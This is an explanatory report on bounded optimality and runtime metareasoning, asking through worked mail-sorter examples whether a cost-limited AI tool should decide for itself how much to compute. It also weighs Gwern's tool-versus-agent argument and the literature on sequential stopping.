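# Bounded optimality and runtime metareasoning: should a cost-limited AI tool decide for itself how much to compute?

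## What do bounded optimality and runtime metareasoning each ask of a machine?

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging computer programs. A program meets it when no other program for the same machine has higher expected utility in the same environment. (Expected utility is the average value of a program's results across the situations it may meet, weighted by how likely each one is.) Runtime metareasoning is a process in which a program, while working on an input, estimates whether further computation is worth its cost and continues or stops accordingly. Both ideas developed in the 1980s and 1990s among artificial intelligence researchers designing machines that had to act before they could finish an ideal calculation. Someone building a tool whose computing costs money can fix the amount of computing in advance or let the tool decide case by case, and it is far from obvious which works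 better once that cost is counted.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, uses the example of a mail-sorting machine that scans the address on each letter and picks a bin. It must route each letter before the next one arrives, or it jams. In a version with invented numbers, there are two bins and letters arrive ten seconds apart. A correct routing scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each second of computing subtracts 0.01. A quick reader takes one second. It picks the right bin 95% of the time on the half of letters with clear addresses, and 60% of the time on the half with smudged ones. A slow reader takes five seconds more and is right 90% of the time on any letter, with errors independent of the quick reader's. The machine could run the slow reader on every letter, on none, or on some.

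### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four properties that a designer might hope to prove of such a system and argue that bounded optimality is the right one to aim for.

*Perfect rationality* is the classical notion from economics and philosophy. A perfectly rational agent takes, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given everything it has observed so far. Real machines need time to work out which action that is, and the definition allows none, so no perfectly rational machine exists outside trivial environments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* recounts a related difficulty that the statistician Leonard Savage noticed in 1967. A person who bets on some remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory of subjective probability, even if the computing cost more than the prize.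 Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

A system with *calculative rationality* eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate, however long that takes. Much of classical AI aimed at this because being able to do the right thing in principle seemed a sensible first goal. But a chess program with this property may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to choose a move. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision that takes more than a few seconds is not much use. A mail sorter that takes an hour to read each address perfectly is also calculatively rational, but the first letter would hold up all the others.

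*Metalevel rationality* takes into account the resources that deliberation uses. Object-level computation is about what to do in the world, such as which bin or which chess move to choose. Metalevel computation is about which object-level computation to run, and when to stop. For each decision, a metalevel-rational system finds the best combination of a computation and the action it leads to. The statistician I. J. Good described this in 1971 as "type II" rationality, the maximisation of expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs"; he called ordinary maximisation type I. One application he had in mind was chess, where the object-level steps are expansions of positions in the tree of possible continuations. With a time limit on each move, a type II program would carry out whichever sequence of expansions picks the best move, out of all those that finish in time.

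Finding that sequence is a metalevel problem, which is often harder than the object-level problem, and solving it uses up the same limited time. Reasoning about how to solve it would use up more, and so on. Russell and Subramanian concede that Good may have meant something looser, a search for a design that keeps deliberation costs down in general. On that reading, he was already close to their own proposal.

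Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, took a different approach. In *satisficing*, a decision-maker looks through the options and takes the first one that reaches a preset aspiration level, without claiming that it is the best. Russell and Subramanian credit satisficing as a description of how people and firms behave, but object that it yielded no general account of how a limited agent should be built. They say that for some problems one can calculate the best aspiration level, but that this leaves the rest of the agent's design unchanged.

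*Bounded optimality* lets the whole design vary by maximising over programs, whereas perfect rationality maximises over actions and metalevel rationality over deliberations. Russell and Subramanian focus on programs because programs generate both the actions and the computations, and are what a designer controls. They compare this to the move in ethics from judging single acts to judging general policies for acting, and cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a department choosing a procedure for admitting doctoral students. Of the procedures the department could follow, the best is the one that does best over all the applications with the hours the staff have, even if it is neither elegant nor illuminating.

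### The formal definition

An *agent function* $f$ maps a history of percepts (everything the sensors have delivered up to time $t$) to an action at time $t$. It specifies an action for every possible history, but not how the machine computes that action. Doing nothing counts as an action, so $f$ also covers times when the machine is still computing.

An *architecture* $M$ is the machine that runs the program. At each time step it takes the program, the program's internal state and the current percept, executes a finite number of instructions, and produces a new internal state and an action. A *program* $l$ is any member of $\mathcal{L}_M$, the set of programs that $M$ can run. Running $l$ on $M$ produces one particular agent function, written $\mathrm{Agent}(l, M)$. The *feasible* functions are the ones that some program produces on that machine:

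$$\mathrm{Feasible}(M) = \{\, f \mid \exists\, l \in \mathcal{L}_M,\ f = \mathrm{Agent}(l, M) \,\}$$

Feasibility is much stricter than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, but it is feasible only if some program on $M$ returns that output at the right moment. The function that a perfectly rational agent would follow is usually infeasible. For example, one can write a tournament chess program that searches to the end of the game and picks the optimal move. Its agent function differs from the perfectly rational one because the program ignores the flag that falls on its clock when it has lost on time.

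Bounded optimality confines the search to what the machine can do:

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

$\mathbf{E}$ stands for the environments the program may meet, with a probability for each. The utility function $U$ assigns a score to the history of the world that results from running program $l$ on machine $M$ in each environment. The value $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the average of these scores, weighted by probability, and argmax selects the program with the highest value. The designer supplies $U$, but the program doesn't have to contain a copy of it, or reason at all, to meet the definition.

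The standard is always attainable, because the maximisation runs only over programs that fit the machine. Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. That is about 67 million bits, so the memory can hold any one of two to the power of 67 million different programs. Far fewer of these play legal chess, and at least one of those, though nobody knows which, has the best expected results against human grandmasters under tournament rules. In *Defining Intelligence*, a conversation for general readers, Russell recommends starting with very restricted machines and environments, where one can solve for the best program given that the machine "can only do a certain amount of computation before the world changes."

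Because the score is an average, a bounded-optimal sorter may misroute a letter that it would have routed correctly with a longer look. Looking longer at every letter of that kind might lower the average, if the penalty for the extra time outweighs the gain in accuracy. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar situation in machine learning, where the best model in a restricted family can be wrong on particular inputs and still beat every other member of the family on average. The paper also makes explicit that programs are compared within a given *program class*, the set of programs being searched for the best one. A different program may be best if the machine, the mix of letters, the penalty per second or the program class changes.

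### The value of one more computation

Metareasoning needs a way to price a computation before running it. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when James Matheson and Good arrived at it independently, Matheson by borrowing from the theory of what a piece of information is worth to a decision-maker. Write $Q(a)$ for the expected utility of action $a$ given what the machine has worked out so far. The value of a computation $c$ is then

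$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q(a \mid \text{result of } c)\big] - \max_a Q(a) - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

The middle term is what the machine would get by acting now. The term before it is what the machine can expect to get by acting after $c$, averaged over the results $c$ might produce. When no computation has positive value, the machine should stop and act.

The quick reader gives a smudged letter a 0.6 probability of belonging in bin A and 0.4 in bin B. Routing it to A at once is worth 0.6. The slow reader will report A with probability 0.58 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), and A is then right with probability 0.93. It will report B with probability 0.42, and B is then right with probability 0.86. Averaged over both reports, the best action is worth 0.90. Five seconds of computing reduce this value by 0.05, so the value of running the slow reader is 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.25, and the machine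 should run it.

With a clear letter, the machine's estimate for bin A starts at 0.95. If the slow reader reports A, the letter goes to A. If it reports B, the estimate falls to 0.68, but A is still the better choice. The letter goes to A either way, so the expected worth of the best action stays at 0.95 and the value of the computation is −0.05. The drop to 0.68 is large, but it adds no value, because a computation is worthwhile only if it can change what the machine does.

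The formula treats $c$ as the last computation before the action. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses a fuller definition, which counts the gain from running $c$ and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose the machine could take further independent readings of the clear letter, each right nine times in ten, at a cost of 0.01 each. A single reading cannot change the bin, so the one-step formula gives −0.01 and the machine stops. Two readings of B would change it, and a plan to take the second reading only if the first is B is worth about 0.02 after costs. Hay and colleagues call the one-step rule "myopic" and prove that whenever it continues, the best possible policy also continues, so it never continues when it should stop, but it often stops too soon. A program that used the fuller definition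 would avoid this mistake but would have more to calculate on every letter.

### Three designs

Designers can use all this at *design time*, when they build, train or tune a system, or at *run time*, when the system answers a particular input. Three designs differ in what they leave for run time.

A *fixed procedure* leaves the machine nothing to decide about its computation. The designers set the amount and order, which are the same for every input. According to Hüllermeier and colleagues, most learning algorithms come close to this, following a fixed course with very few choice points.

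A *compiled control rule*, which the designers work out beforehand, varies the computation with the input. Suppose the sorter's quick reader gives its preferred bin a probability $p$ below 0.9. Running the slow reader raises the expected worth of the best action from $p$ to 0.9 but deducts 0.05, so it is worthwhile whenever $p$ is below 0.85. An engineer can work this out once and install the instruction "run the slow reader if confidence is below 0.85". At run time the program compares two numbers and doesn't estimate the value of computing. Satisficing with a preset aspiration level is also a compiled control rule, since the length of the search depends on the options that turn up but the stopping test is fixed.

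In *runtime metareasoning*, the program itself estimates, as it runs, what further computation on the current letter would be worth, and acts on that estimate. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe ML-Plan, which searches for a good learning method for a given set of data. It uses the data and what it has already tried to reason about when to stop searching and choose among the best candidates. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes point out in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (2026) that most existing methods control only how long an agent thinks before it acts.

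*Self-direction* here means a system's control over its own computation, whether by a compiled control rule or by runtime metareasoning. The distinction between those two matters for cost, as the sorter's numbers show. Suppose that a runtime estimate of the slow reader's value takes three seconds per letter, and that looking up a threshold takes no time worth counting. The net worth of a letter is then:

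| Program | Clear letter | Smudged letter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: quick reader only | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.765 |
| Fixed: both readers on every letter | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.865 |
| Compiled rule: slow reader below 0.85 confidence | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.890 |
| Runtime metareasoning: three-second estimate | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.860 |

The metareasoning program makes the right decision about the slow reader on every letter, but it still scores slightly lower than a program that runs both readers on everything. It would score higher than that program if its estimate took less than two and a half seconds. In this example it could not outscore the compiled rule however fast the estimate was, because the estimate always leads to the same decision as the threshold, which takes no extra time. If the value of a second changed in ways the engineer had not foreseen, the threshold would be wrong and the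 estimate might be worth the time it takes.

The table has no row for bounded optimality because bounded optimality is the standard used to rank the rows. Time spent metareasoning lowers $V$ at the same rate as time spent reading addresses. A program may therefore be bounded-optimal or fall well short whether or not it metareasons. Russell and Subramanian similarly described the practical metareasoning methods of their day as useful, but had no reason to think them optimal.

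Which program is bounded-optimal therefore depends on the program class. Among the four programs in the table, it is the compiled rule. If the two programs that direct their own computation are removed, the program that runs both readers every time becomes bounded-optimal, even though the machine and the mail are the same. Russell and Subramanian's theorems show that a single fixed procedure is the best program when the deadline is known or when each unit of delay lowers utility by the same amount, but they concern a class in which every program is a fixed sequence of procedures.

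## Why think that a capable tool must direct its own computation?

Adding self-directing programs to the class gives a designer more programs to choose from, and it can seem obvious that the best of them will direct its own computation. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues for something close to this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay answers a 2011 proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who suggested that advanced AI would be far safer as a *tool*. A tool works out which option scores best and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, and a person decides what to do. An *agent* carries out the best option itself.

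Gwern expects agents to displace tools, partly for economic reasons. People want the job done rather than advice about it, and a person who approves every step slows the system down. If human approval takes up half the time a trading system needs to make a decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed. Gwern's less familiar claim is that an agent should be better even at the tool's own job of answering questions, because the methods that train a system to act in the world can also train it to manage its computation.

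### Choices inside a computation

In Gwern's essay, "actions" include choosing which parts of an input to process, how long to keep computing, which examples to train on, how to design the network and what new data to collect, as well as physical movements like those of a robot arm.

The amount of computation is the item closest to this report's subject. Some neural networks can pass their working state through the same layers repeatedly, deciding after each pass whether to answer or run another. If training rewards accuracy alone, such a network learns to use as many passes as it can. Designers therefore penalize each pass, and the network learns to stop early on easy inputs and continue on hard ones. Gwern notes that the right penalty depends on the price of processors and on what the results are worth to people. Most inputs are far from the boundary between one answer and another, so extra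 passes on them are mostly wasted, and Gwern expects the flexible network to reach a given accuracy with less computation than one with a fixed number of passes.

This is self-direction, but it is closer to a compiled control rule than to runtime metareasoning. The penalty for each pass is applied during training. At run time the network computes a stopping signal using weights fixed in training, and it need not estimate the value of another pass. *Attention*, another of Gwern's main examples, is even further from runtime metareasoning. It lets a network give some parts of the input more weight than others, but in its standard form the network performs the same number of operations regardless of which parts it favors. By the definitions used here, a network with attention can therefore be a fixed procedure.

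### The argument from adaptive methods

Gwern supports the claim about intelligence with results from statistics. The argument runs:

1. Methods that choose each step in the light of earlier results often beat methods that fix every step in advance.
2. Computing an answer is a problem of the same kind, because some steps are more informative than others and which ones they are depends on the input.
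3. So a system that chooses its computations as it goes will often beat one that does not.

To support the first premise, Gwern cites clinical trials that stop early, adaptive experiments that can gain 50% or more over splitting the sample evenly, and *bandit* problems, in which a learner divides trials among options of unknown value.

The gain from stopping early is easy to work out for a mail sorter. Suppose the sorter has a weak reader that picks the right one of two equally likely bins 70% of the time, with independent errors, and can look at a letter as often as it likes. Each reading for bin A multiplies the odds on A by 7/3, and each reading for B divides them by 7/3, so all that matters is how far one bin is ahead. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, give the stopping rule for this case. If the reader is right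 with probability $p$ and the designer will tolerate an error rate of $\delta$, the machine should stop when the lead reaches

$$\left\lceil \frac{\log\big((1-\delta)/\delta\big)}{\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)} \right\rceil$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this is 2.94/0.85, or about 3.5, which rounds up to 4. A lead of four means odds of (7/3)<sup>4</sup>, about 30 to 1, so the sorter is right 96.7% of the time. It takes 9.3 readings on average. A sorter that takes a fixed number of readings and goes with the majority needs 19 to be right as often, so stopping early saves 51% of the readings. About a quarter of letters need only four readings, but about 7% need more than 19, which is a problem if the next letter is due.

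Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, prove how large this saving can be when evidence arrives as a continuous noisy signal. If the designer sets the same limit on both kinds of error, the sequential test cuts the average observation time by 36% to 75%. The saving is 51% at 95% accuracy and 58% at 99%. It approaches 75% so slowly that a 74% saving requires an error probability of about 2 × 10<sup>−40</sup>. With unequal limits on the two errors, the saving can shrink to almost nothing.

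Language models offer a direct application, because a common way to make them more reliable is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. In *ConSol*, Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) replaced a fixed 40 samples with the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s. Across five pairings of a model with a benchmark, the test used 64% to 89% fewer tokens, the units of text developers usually pay for. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the 40-sample figure in four pairings. In the fifth it rose from 70% to 80%, which is only three more correct answers on a 30-problem benchmark. Some of the saving came from deliberately giving up early, on weak evidence, when no answer seemed likely to dominate. Forty samples is also a generous baseline, but in a simulation that varied the fixed number from 1 to 40, a variant of the test still needed fewer samples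 on average for the same consistency.

So the first premise is often true, but not in every field, and the exceptions include some of the fields that Gwern draws on. The sorter's rule used the 70% figure, which a designer may not have. For two options, *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) reports that sequential methods can be faster on average when the possible parameters are fully specified, but lose this advantage when the parameters are unknown.

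Bandits with a fixed number of trials are a clearer exception. Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023), in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*, study the choice between two options that each yield a success or a failure, such as two versions of a web page. They prove that any algorithm that beats an even split of the trials on some pairs of options must do worse on others, judged by how fast the error rate falls as the number of trials grows. Adaptive methods do better with many options, where an even split wastes most of its trials on poor ones. *Box Thirding* (2026) notes that an algorithm that favours promising options makes far fewer wrong choices in practice.

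Adaptive measurement also has a limited benefit in the worst case. Krieg, Novak and Ullrich (2024), in *On the power of adaption and randomization*, consider methods that approximate an unknown function from a limited number of measurements. When the set of possible functions is convex and symmetric, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members and the negative of each, a deterministic method can at most halve the worst-case error by choosing its measurements adaptively. This is roughly because every measurement might come back zero. The adaptive method then follows one particular sequence of measurements, which a designer could have fixed beforehand, and in a symmetric set this uninformative case is nearly as bad as any other.

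The limit is looser for other problems. *On the power of adaption and randomization 2* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2026) shows that for convex sets in general, a fixed method with 2*n* − 1 measurements has a worst-case error at most 27*n* times that of the best adaptive or randomised method with *n*. For some problems, methods that are both adaptive and randomised reduce the error by nearly a factor of order *n*. These limits concern worst-case error, so they don't contradict the sorter's 51%, which is an average over letters.

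### Can the freedom to choose do harm?

Gwern's other argument is more general and does not depend on any particular statistical method. Gwern calls it a "trivial proof":

1. An agent can do whatever a tool can do, by taking no action except to report its answer.
2. An agent can learn where further action is unhelpful, and refrain there.
3. So an agent never does worse than a tool, and does better wherever action helps.

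Doerks and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they observe that a fixed stopping time is one special case of a stopping rule, so the best rule cannot be slower on average than the best fixed time. In symbols, if every policy in a set $\mathcal{T}$ is also in a larger set $\mathcal{A}$, then

$$\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{A}} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{T}} V(\pi)$$

This is correct for sets of policies, where a policy maps situations to actions and selecting an action takes no computation. The sorter's stopping rule nearly meets that condition, because it only has to keep a count and compare it with four.

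On a real machine, a program that chooses has to spend time and memory on choosing. If "agent" means any program that checks whether to continue, an agent that always decides against further action still spends time and memory on the check, so it is not the same program as the tool and may score lower. The set of agents then no longer contains the set of tools, and the inequality does not follow. If "agent" instead covers every program the machine can run, including those that never check anything, the inequality holds, but the best "agent" may be a fixed procedure. In the earlier mail-sorting comparison, the three-second estimate was enough to make its program score lower than one that ran both readers on everything.

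Huang and colleagues describe a case where the computation needed to choose grows much faster than that. They want to stop sampling a language model as soon as its most likely answer is clear, when there are more than two possible answers. The program has data from earlier questions on how probable the most common answer, the second most common and so on tend to be, but not on which answer holds which rank in the new question. The exact rule adds up the probability of every way of matching the observed answers to those ranks, and eight answers can have up to 40,320 matchings.

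In a test by Huang and colleagues with eight answers and a 95% confidence target, the exact rule took an average of 12.05 samples and 29.8 milliseconds of computing. A simpler rule, which tracks the two leading answers and lumps the rest together, took 12.38 samples and 14.2 milliseconds. Both picked the most likely answer about 96% of the time. A language model often takes seconds to produce an answer, so either rule adds little delay at this size. With fifteen answers there are 32 million times as many matchings, so at the same rate the exact rule would need about 11 days per question. Huang and colleagues prove that, when the probabilities are known, the simpler rule needs no more samples than the exact one in the limit of very small error rates.

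An agent needs computation to notice the problem and switch to the simpler rule, which leads back to the regress that Good's type II rationality faces. Huang and colleagues avoided this regress by choosing the rule themselves at design time. Choosing at run time is worthwhile on a particular machine if it saves more computation than it uses.

Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes enough data for the agent to learn where its actions are unhelpful, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of exploration to outweigh the losses. A sorter that must misroute a few hundred letters while it learns when to use the slow reader may be worth having in a national sorting office but not in a village one. Gwern also grants that self-directing systems are harder to build, can need much more computation to train, and may use data either more or less efficiently overall, but maintains that they eventually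 perform better. Most of these drawbacks come from learning to choose, and they matter less as the number of inputs grows. The qualifications omit the computation needed to make the choice on each input, which does not diminish with more inputs.

### Where the intelligence comes from

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes a different point, about where an agent's intelligence comes from. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) and the discussion below it, he accepts that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that tools alone would not bring the same economic benefits. He compares a large language model to a forklift. A person driving a forklift can outlift a champion weightlifter, and it makes sense to credit the strength to the combination of person and machine. Nearly all the computation goes into training the model to predict the next token in a fixed body of text,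 and a little further training or prompting turns it into a chatbot or a trading agent.

Barak argues on practical grounds that a system cannot make the trillions of small adjustments that training may involve if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. Tools and agents therefore specialise, with a big static model doing most of the computation and many different agents drawing on it. One commenter replied that a good predictor is very easy to turn into an agent, which Barak had already said, and that competition pushes people to do it. A more serious problem is that Barak's estimate of the predictor's share of the computation, 99.9%, described models of 2023, before developers began to train reasoning models heavily with reinforcement learning.

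Even at 99.9%, Barak's point would not settle the question about run time, because it concerns how a model acquires its abilities. A model trained entirely on static text can still answer some questions after three samples and others after sixty. The stopping rule in *ConSol* varied the number of samples in this way without changing the underlying models.

### Computing and acting

That rule also gives a system control over its computation without any power to act in the world. It decides when to stop sampling and then hands a person an answer. The reverse combination exists too. A mail sorter that runs the quick reader once on every letter has no say over its computation, yet it moves the mail. Gwern uses "agency" for both abilities, and the essay's conclusions depend on them to different degrees:

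| Gwern's conclusion | Control over computation | Action in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are faster because no person has to approve each step | Not needed | Needed |
| Networks that vary their number of passes need less computing for a given accuracy | Needed | Not needed |
| Systems that select their own training examples and settings learn better | Needed at design time | Not needed |
| Systems that run experiments or learn from users' responses find out more | Optional | Needed |

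The economic argument belongs to the first row, and commercial evidence is needed to tell whether buyers behave as it predicts. Pressure to cut computing costs is most relevant to the second row. The third can result in a fixed procedure, because engineers can use a search program to choose the training data and the network's design, then release a network that uses the same amount of computation on every input. A company could accept all of Gwern's claims about adaptive computation and still have a person approve every action.

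## When is a fixed procedure provably the best program?

It is hard to prove that a single fixed procedure can be the best program, as Russell and Subramanian did, because the proof has to cover every other program in the class. Zilberstein and Carlin (2010), in *Bounded Rationality in Multiagent Systems Using Decentralized Metareasoning*, call bounded optimality a stronger guarantee than optimal metareasoning, but much harder to achieve. Russell and Subramanian achieved it by keeping the tasks, the machine and the programs simple, and how strongly their theorems count against letting a tool decide how much to compute depends on those simplifications.

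### Tasks, procedures and deadlines

The tasks are *episodic*. For the mail sorter, an episode begins when a letter arrives and ends when the machine acts on it. The next letter then comes at random from the same mix, whatever happened to the last one, and the total utility is the sum over letters. A program that does better on average per letter therefore does better overall, and the designer can treat each letter as a separate decision. This also means that time saved on one letter can't be used on another.

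A program is a fixed sequence of *decision procedures*. Each procedure is a black box that takes an input and recommends an action. It has a run time $t$ and a quality $q$, which is the expected reward from its recommendation if the machine could act on it without delay. For the sorter, $q$ is the probability of choosing the right bin, averaged over all letters.

The machine runs the procedures in order and gives each the same scanned image. When time runs out or the sequence ends, it takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure that has finished. It never combines recommendations or checks whether two procedures agree.

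Russell and Subramanian consider three kinds of time pressure. With a *fixed deadline*, an action is worth the same at any moment until a known time $t_d$ and nothing afterwards. With a *fixed time cost*, each unit of delay subtracts the same amount $c$, as when a taxi waits with its meter running. No real task works like this indefinitely, because utilities have a finite range, but the approximation is useful over short periods. With a *stochastic deadline*, the designer knows only the probability $P_d(t)$ that the deadline has arrived by time $t$. A signal called a *herald* marks the deadline's arrival, and the machine immediately gives its best answer so far. In the sorting office, the herald is the arrival of the next letter.

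### Known deadlines and constant costs

Suppose the deadline falls at a known time $t_d$. The machine runs a sequence of procedures and acts on the best one that finishes by then, say $r_k$, so the sequence scores $q_k$. A program consisting of $r_k$ alone would also score $q_k$, because it skips the earlier procedures and so also finishes in time. Therefore, no sequence can beat the single procedure with the highest quality among those that meet the deadline (Theorem 1).

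Theorem 2 covers a fixed cost $c$ per unit of time. The machine now runs the whole sequence, acts on the best answer, and pays for all the time it used. If $r_k$ is again the procedure with the highest quality, then

$$q_k - c\sum_{i=1}^{m} t_i \;\le\; q_k - c\,t_k \;\le\; \max_i\,(q_i - c\,t_i)$$

The first step holds because the whole sequence takes at least as long as $r_k$ alone. The second holds because $r_k$ is one of the procedures on the right-hand side. The best program is therefore the single procedure with the highest $q - ct$.

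The two readers from the earlier mail-sorting example illustrate both theorems. The quick reader has an average quality of 0.775 and takes one second, while the slow reader has a quality of 0.9 and takes five. If letters arrive exactly ten seconds apart and there is no other penalty for time, the designer should install only the slow reader. With the earlier penalty of 0.01 per second, the slow reader is still better, at 0.85 against 0.765. The quick reader becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds about 0.031 per second.

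Both proofs depend on the machine acting on only one answer. A preliminary procedure takes time and contributes nothing to the final choice, so the designer can always drop it.

### Why an uncertain deadline can favour a sequence

If the deadline may come at any moment, a preliminary procedure has a use: it supplies an answer in case the better one is late. Write $T_i$ for the time at which the $i$-th procedure in the sequence finishes, and $Q_i$ for the best quality among the first $i$. The value of the sequence is

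$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[P_d(T_{i+1}) - P_d(T_i)\big]\,Q_i$$

with $P_d(T_{m+1})$ set to 1. Each bracket is the probability that the deadline arrives after procedure $i$ finishes and before procedure $i+1$ does, and $Q_i$ is what the machine has in hand during that interval.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the formula with three rules. Rule $r_1$ has quality 0.2 and takes two seconds, $r_2$ has quality 0.5 and takes five, and $r_3$ has quality 0.7 and takes seven. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds. In the sequence $r_1r_2$, the first rule finishes at two seconds and the second at seven. The machine has nothing for the first two seconds, an answer worth 0.2 for the next five, and one worth 0.5 for the last three, so the value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation gives the value of every sensible program:

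| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 2 | 0.16 |
| $r_2$ | 5 | 0.25 |
| $r_3$ | 7 | 0.21 |
| $r_1r_2$ | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| $r_1r_3$ | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| $r_2r_3$ | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| $r_1r_2r_3$ | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

Russell and Subramanian correctly call $r_1r_2$ a bounded-optimal sequence for this task, but $r_2$ alone does equally well, so the example doesn't show a sequence beating a single rule.

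The tie is a consequence of the numbers they chose. Suppose the deadline is uniform over $L$ seconds, and a designer is thinking of running rule $a$ before a better rule $b$. Rule $a$ provides an answer while $b$ is running, which is worth $q_a t_b / L$. It also delays $b$, which loses $q_b t_a / L$. As long as both rules can finish before the last possible deadline, running $a$ first pays exactly when

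$$\frac{q_a}{t_a} > \frac{q_b}{t_b}$$

or, in words, when the preliminary rule has more quality per second of run time. All three rules in the example have 0.1 per second, so the gain and the loss cancel. If $r_1$ had a quality of 0.3 instead of 0.2, the sequence $r_1r_2$ would score 0.30, while the best single rule would still score 0.25. Sequences are useful, then, when returns diminish, so that a quick procedure gets much of the benefit of a slow one.

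The formula accounts for the risk of being late but not the cost of computing, which matters if the tool's owner pays by the second. In the original example, $r_2$ alone runs for 3.75 seconds on average before it finishes or the deadline stops it. The sequence $r_1r_2$ runs for 4.55 seconds on average, and $r_1r_2r_3$ always runs until the deadline, which is five seconds on average. Any small charge for machine time breaks the tie in favour of $r_2$ alone. With the improved $r_1$, the sequence is best only if a second costs less than about 0.022. Above that price, the two-second rule $r_1$ alone is best.

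A sequence can beat a single procedure only because the herald, which is outside the program, signals when to stop. Russell and Subramanian leave aside the case in which the deadline passes without warning, but the argument for Theorem 2 settles it for a program that acts when its sequence ends. Running only the best procedure in the sequence gives the same answer sooner, so it is less likely to be late. Without a warning, $r_1r_2$ would act at seven seconds and score 0.15, while $r_2$ alone would score 0.25. The sequence still counts as a fixed procedure, even though some letters get less computing than others, because the arrival of the next letter, rather than a decision by the program, cuts the run short.

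### Finding the best sequence

With 40 procedures to choose from, a designer could not try every possible order. Three lemmas reduce the work.

An optimal sequence never needs to run a worse procedure after a better one, because the machine would discard the worse answer, and skipping that procedure lets the later ones finish sooner. It also never needs to run a procedure directly before one that is faster and at least as good. Adding a better procedure at the end never does harm, since the machine keeps its earlier answer until the new one is ready, but this holds only because computing carries no penalty before the deadline.

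So the designer has only to decide which procedures to include, and can then sort them by quality. That still leaves 2<sup>40</sup> selections, about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian avoid listing them by *dynamic programming*, a method that builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. Number the procedures in order of quality, and let $S(i,t)$ be the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure $i$ finishing at time $t$. Then

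$$S(i,t) = \max_{0 \le k < i}\Big[S(k,\,t-t_i) + (q_i - q_k)\big(1 - P_d(t)\big)\Big]$$

where $k = 0$ stands for having no earlier procedure, with value and quality zero. If procedure $i$ follows procedure $k$, it raises the quality in hand from $q_k$ to $q_i$, but this helps only if the deadline has not arrived by time $t$.

For the three rules, $S(1,2)$ is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Adding $r_2$, which finishes at seven seconds, contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so $S(2,7)$ is 0.25. Adding $r_3$ would contribute nothing, because it would finish at 14 seconds, when the deadline has certainly passed.

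By Theorem 3, this method finds an optimal sequence in a number of steps proportional to $n^2L$, where $n$ is the number of procedures and $L$ is the sum of their run times. For 40 procedures that take 1, 2, ..., 40 seconds, $n^2L$ is about 1.3 million. Measuring time in finer units increases $L$ and therefore the number of steps. Russell and Subramanian had no proof that the general problem is intrinsically hard, but they cite John Binder's result that an algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the worst case if it can learn the deadline distribution only by querying its value at individual times.

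Faster methods, whose running time depends only on $n$, exist for three common distributions of the deadline. If the deadline is spread evenly over a period longer than all the procedures take together, the chance that it falls during a given procedure depends on how long the procedure takes, not on when it starts, and about $n^2$ steps are enough (Theorem 4). If the period is shorter than that, as in the three-rule example, some sequences run past the last possible deadline. The method has to cut them off, which brings it to about $n^3$ steps (Theorem 5). Under an exponential distribution, the deadline is just as likely to arrive in the next second however long the machine has already waited, and the method again needs about $n^2$ steps (Theorem 6).

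The designer does all this work once, before the first letter arrives. At run time the machine follows a list.

### The simulated mail sorter

To see how much a sequence could gain, Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter that could choose among 40 neural networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that runs for $t$ seconds reads the address correctly with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$, which is 59% after one second, 93% after three and 99% after five, so returns diminish steeply. If the next letter arrives before any network has finished, the machine sends the current letter to a reject bin. The gaps between letters follow a Poisson distribution, and the simulation varied the average gap.

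They compared four programs: the optimal sequence, the best single network, a network whose run time equals the average gap so it finishes about half the time, and a network short enough to finish 90% of the time. The best single network was a realistic alternative because an existing sorter, described by Boser and colleagues in 1992, used a single network on a chip.

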